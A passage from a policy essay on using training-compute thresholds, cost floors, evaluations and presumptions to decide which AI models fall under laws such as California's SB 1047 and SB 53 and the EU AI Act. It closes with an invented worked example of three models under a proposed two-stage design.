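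Under the final version, a state agency would have updated the compute figures by January 2027 and then every year, subject to a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's summary. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the cost floor would have risen only with consumer prices. That floor would have greatly limited the agency's power to cover more models. At the $140 million assumed earlier for 10^26 operations, the $100 million floor buys about 7 × 10^25. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to 10^25 to cover more efficient models, those trained with less than 7 × 10^25 operations would still have been exempt because they cost too little.

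An extra cost condition also seems to have left a gap for altered models. The original developer had to take reasonable care to make "derivatives" of its model safe, but a copy with too little fine-tuning to count as a new covered model was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. A court might have avoided this result, but stripping the safeguards from an open model can cost far less than $1 million.

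### A cheap screen followed by an evaluation

Lawmakers can also apply conditions in sequence. A test that is easy to apply determines which developers have light duties, such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model. The evaluation results then determine which of those developers have heavy duties.

Heim and Koessler recommend this design, with compute as the first filter. They argue that the first filter has to be easy to measure early in a model's life, which rules out capability evaluations and, before release, the number of users. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights, can start at the compute threshold, but developers should be able to drop them if the evaluation shows they aren't needed. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

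*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, gives more guarded support. It says lawmakers shouldn't use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a low-effort first screen.

The invented country from the earlier threshold comparison shows when a second stage helps. Its widest design, a threshold at 10^25 plus a domain test, covered 19 of the 20 dangerous models and 211 harmless ones. Imposing heavy duties on all of them gave a loss of 1,155. Suppose instead that developers have light duties until an evaluation, which correctly flags 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that light duties don't make dangerous models any safer.

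- dangerous models missed: 1 by the screen and 3.8 by the evaluation, for a loss of 480
- harmless models with heavy duties: 21.1 × 5 = 105.5
- harmless models with light duties only: 189.9 × 1 = 189.9
- total loss: about 775

The evaluation reduces the loss by a third, before counting the cost of the tests. But adding it to the narrower design, a threshold of 10^26 plus the domain test, would raise the loss from 775 to 877. That screen catches only 55 harmless models, so there are few for the evaluation to release, and the evaluation wrongly clears three of the 15 dangerous ones. On these figures, adding an evaluation as a second stage is worthwhile only if fewer than about 15% of the models caught by the screen are dangerous.

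A two-stage trigger therefore needs a wide screen and a good evaluation. If the evaluation has an 80% recognition rate, the two-stage design with the wide screen only matches the loss from imposing heavy duties on everyone caught by the narrower screen. With a 90% rate, its loss would fall to about 585.

Several American laws and bills have tiers of duties that only look like two stages. SB 53, for example, uses revenue to identify developers that can afford heavier duties, but doesn't test whether their models need them. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a two-stage design. Heim and Koessler argue that its codes of practice can, and should, make the required safeguards depend on evaluation results.

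### Models the screen never sends for testing

No evaluation can catch a dangerous model that the screen misses, because nobody tests the models that the screen doesn't flag. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute screen would miss, but argues that this would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, at a cost that would ruin many start-ups.

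The cost is a serious problem. At the earlier estimate of about $300,000 for 299 attempts at one test, testing all 1,000 models in the invented country would cost $300 million, while testing the 40 above 10^26 would cost $12 million. But the article defends compute thresholds as a way to notice a danger when it first appears, on the grounds that this will probably happen in the largest models. It deliberately does not address what to do once smaller models have the same ability. So it makes a good case for using a compute screen, but a much weaker case for using only that screen.

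Lawmakers can add screens for particular kinds of small models. For biology, Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold could make sense for language models trained on a lot of biological data, though there is little research on how those models improve with scale. They are more doubtful about using one for specialised tools. A screen based on data or function suits those tools better.

### Presumptions and safe harbours

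Evaluations often give unclear results, so a two-stage trigger also has to specify who must prove what. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumptively puts general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk category. Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model doesn't belong there, but the provider bears the burden of proof. If it offers no evidence, or the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the model stays covered.

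It is less clear what the provider has to prove. According to Heim and Koessler, it must show that the model poses no systemic risk, while according to the Center for Data Innovation, it must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A model that matches the most advanced models at law and translation but has almost no ability in biology or hacking might pass the first test and fail the second.

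Below 10^25 FLOP, the burden shifts to the Commission, which has to make the case for designating a model. Suppose two models have the same inconclusive test results, but one took 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the other took 0.99 × 10^25. The first is covered and the second is probably exempt. The compute figure matters most for models like these, because strong evidence should lead to the same answer on either side of the threshold.

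A safe harbour guarantees that a developer who meets stated conditions is exempt from a law, or counts as complying with it, whatever anyone later learns about the model. SB 53's compute threshold works as a safe harbour for smaller models, because no official can add a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This gives their developers certainty, but it also prevents the regulator from adding a model it later realizes should have been covered.

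SB 1047 once contained something between a rule and a standard. In the California Legislature's June 2024 text, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training a covered model if it had reasonable assurance that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It could also claim the exemption if the model would be no more capable than one that was already exempt, or than a model outside the law that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer made the decision itself and certified its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake would avoid penalties if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

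| Device | Starting position | Who has to show what | Result if the evidence is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU presumption above 10^25 | Covered | The provider, that its model doesn't belong in the category | Covered |
| EU designation below 10^25 | Exempt unless it has high-impact capabilities | The Commission, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent | Exempt |
| SB 1047's exemption, June 2024 | Covered | The developer, to its own satisfaction, under penalty of perjury | Covered, if the developer judges honestly |
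| Safe harbour below a line | Exempt | Nobody | Exempt |

Letting developers exempt themselves saves time and money, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that it may not work. An earlier New York AI law let companies decide whether it covered them, and few acknowledged that it did. SB 1047's exemption also allowed errors to spread, because if the first developer was wrong about its model, every later developer with a similar model could cite that exemption.

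Legislators later removed the provision in SB 1047 that let developers exempt their own models from the full duties. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the removal for making the bill more expensive without making anyone safer. That seems right for large harmless models, which could then no longer be exempted. The EU's version of the exemption avoids most of the problem with self-exemption, because the Commission can reject a provider's arguments.

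In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi expected the $100 million cost condition to have little practical effect, because a developer spending less than that would be following someone who had already trained a bigger model, and could have claimed the exemption anyway. This holds only if the bigger model was harmless. The follower couldn't have used a dangerous model to claim the exemption, but the cost condition would have released the follower from the law entirely.

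### Ways to update the figure

If a statute fixes the threshold, only the legislature can change it. SB 53 adds a yearly review. California's Department of Technology can advise the Legislature on whom the law should cover, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The review at least brings the question to legislators, but the threshold stays the same until they pass another bill.

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware may be a misunderstanding, because cheaper computing lets more people reach 10^25 FLOP but doesn't make a model trained with that much compute more dangerous. They also point out that the provision leaves out two good reasons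 to change the threshold: better knowledge of which models are risky, and changes in how well society can cope with them.

These reasons can conflict. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure, but Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic improvement only as an upper limit on how fast it might have to fall. If companies' defences against hacking improve just as quickly, the figure can stay where it is. Heim and Koessler suggest that American officials review their figure at least every couple of months.

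A regulator may also need to replace the metric. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends allowing for this from the start. The history of computer export controls supports that advice, since officials kept raising the MTOPS threshold long after MTOPS had stopped being a good measure. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators, while the final version of SB 1047 let the agency change only the numbers.

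A fourth method ties the threshold to the leading models, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. This would keep the number of covered models steadier than a fixed threshold would. Under Epoch AI's projections, a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover about seven times as many notable models in 2030 as in 2027. If the largest run grew 4-fold each year, a threshold at a tenth of it would rise 64-fold over those three years and cover only the companies whose training runs kept pace.

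But a relative line stops covering models that are still dangerous. Suppose the line is a tenth of the largest run, which is 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and 4 × 10^27 in 2027. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 is above the line in the first year and below it in the second, although the model hasn't changed. The line can also move suddenly. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the line would jump to 10^27 and might exempt most of its competitors. And a developer planning a run can't work out the line if the leader keeps its compute secret. A regulator could reduce the last two problems by publishing one figure each January and limiting how much it can change in a year.

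The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask CAISI, the government testing body, to write a definition based on relevant capabilities and update it regularly. A trigger could combine this definition with a relative compute threshold. It could cover any model that is near the frontier, to catch unfamiliar dangers, or that a fixed test shows to have a known dangerous capability. The fixed test would keep covering models with that capability after the frontier had moved past them.

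### How long a change takes

An American agency usually has to go through "notice and comment" to change a figure in its regulations. It publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, gives the public time to comment, responds to the comments and publishes a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that getting to the final rule takes several months to several years. If the rule is economically significant, a White House office called OIRA also reviews its costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

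Suppose a rule takes 14 months: three for OIRA review, two for public comment, seven for the agency to respond and finish the rule, and two more before it takes effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a threshold that was right at the start will be about 3.6 times too high by the time it applies. The agency can allow for this by setting the threshold for the period when the rule will be in force, but it then has to defend a forecast.

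An agency can skip some or all of the procedure for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did when it waived the waiting period for its October 2023 rule on AI chips. Good cause would be harder to show for a routine yearly update, which everyone could see coming. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline in the statute. But the delay gives people time to comment, which can reveal mistakes and make officials answer for their choices.

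An agency could also put a formula through notice and comment once, then publish each year's result. The merger notification threshold already works this way, rising with the size of the economy. The government publishes agreed statistics on the size of the economy, but nobody has an agreed measure of how fast training methods are improving. A formula based on the largest known training run would be easier to calculate.

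Very little updating has happened so far. At the end of August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation still listed the original compute figures for the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and there is no sign that any of them had changed by December. The main change was to the conditions around New York's figure. In March 2026, the state's legislators amended the RAISE Act to remove a $100 million cost floor, which widened the trigger, and the coverage of distilled models, which narrowed it.

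### One design and three models

The following three models are invented, and so are the details of the design.

- A large company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, for about $420 million.
- A start-up trains a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP at a cost of about $7 million. A 400-billion-parameter teacher wrote three trillion of the tokens. The start-up plans to publish the weights.
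- A university laboratory trains a model with 33 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of protein data, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP at a cost of about $280,000. It also plans to publish the weights.

Existing and past triggers would treat them as follows.

| Trigger | Large model | Distilled model | Biological model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Covered | Covered if its compute suggests it matches a 10^26 model of 2024 | Exempt |
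| SB 1047, final text | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Executive Order 14110's figures | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Presumed covered | Covered if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it | Probably outside the category |
| SB 53 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

Counting the synthetic data, as the EU does, brings the distilled model to only 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A two-stage design could cover all three. A developer must notify the regulator 30 days before training if it plans to use more than 10^25 FLOP, more than 100 billion tokens written by a model that already has heavy duties, or more than 100 billion tokens of biological sequence data. The regulator publishes a list of models with heavy duties so that developers can check the second condition. The regulator can also call in a model that meets none of the conditions if it gives written reasons. A developer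 that notifies must secure the weights and may not release the model until independent testers have examined it.

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence | When | How failure would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | The developer, under fixed conditions | Its training plan, which officials can check against invoices and data records | 30 days before training | Many models just below a line, or a released model that should have been on the register |
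| Evaluation | Independent testers | Published tests with a minimum level of effort | Within 60 days of the end of training | A second team gets a much better result from the same model |
| Heavy duties | The regulator, with written reasons | The test report and the developer's reply | Within 30 days of the report | Incidents involving cleared models |
| Yearly update | The regulator | Tests on a random sample of models outside the screen | Every January | Sampled models do as well as covered ones |

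The large model meets the first condition, so its developer knows about the duties before spending anything. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP needs heavy duties unless the company shows otherwise. Testers find that the model takes over a simulated company network in four of ten attempts, so the heavy duties apply. If the presumption were too broad, officials would see in the records that models of this size kept passing their evaluations easily.

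The distilled model meets the second condition, so the law presumes that it has whatever dangerous ability put its teacher on the list. The start-up can rebut this by showing that the true success rate is probably no more than 5%. The model fails all 59 attempts at the network test, which would be just enough to rebut the presumption. But since the start-up wants to publish the weights, the testers fine-tune the model using 1% of its original compute and try again. This time it succeeds six times. The regulator lets the start-up offer the model through its own servers, with safeguards and monitoring, but not publish the weights.

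This stage depends on the start-up admitting where its data came from. If it bought three trillion tokens from the teacher's developer, the regulator could detect a false answer from that company's sales records. If it ran an openly available teacher on rented chips, the rental records would show only that it had used a lot of computing. The regulator might learn the truth only when someone noticed how closely the student's answers resembled the teacher's.

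The biological model meets the third condition. Most models that meet it are probably harmless and come from laboratories with little money, so the regulator pays for the evaluation and has to prove that heavy duties are needed. The model designs harmless stand-ins for a dangerous protein, and a panel of biologists checks the designs. Three think the model would help someone make the dangerous protein, and two disagree.

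Under the usual burden of proof, a regulator that found this evidence inconclusive would have to let the laboratory publish. If the majority is right, nobody can recall the copies. A reasonable exception would let the regulator delay publishing of the weights once, for another 60 days, while a second panel repeats the work. The laboratory could share the model with approved researchers in the meantime. If the second panel also splits, someone has to choose between risking a permanent miss and risking a false alarm that can be corrected later. For a model that might help design a pathogen, the law should probably favour restricting the weights, with a review after six months.

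The design would still miss many specialised models. A protein model trained on 20 billion tokens meets none of the conditions, and its developer has no duty to tell anyone about it. The random sample might include it, but only if officials know that it exists. Otherwise, officials could first learn of a mistake from a paper describing what the model can do, published on the same day as the weights.
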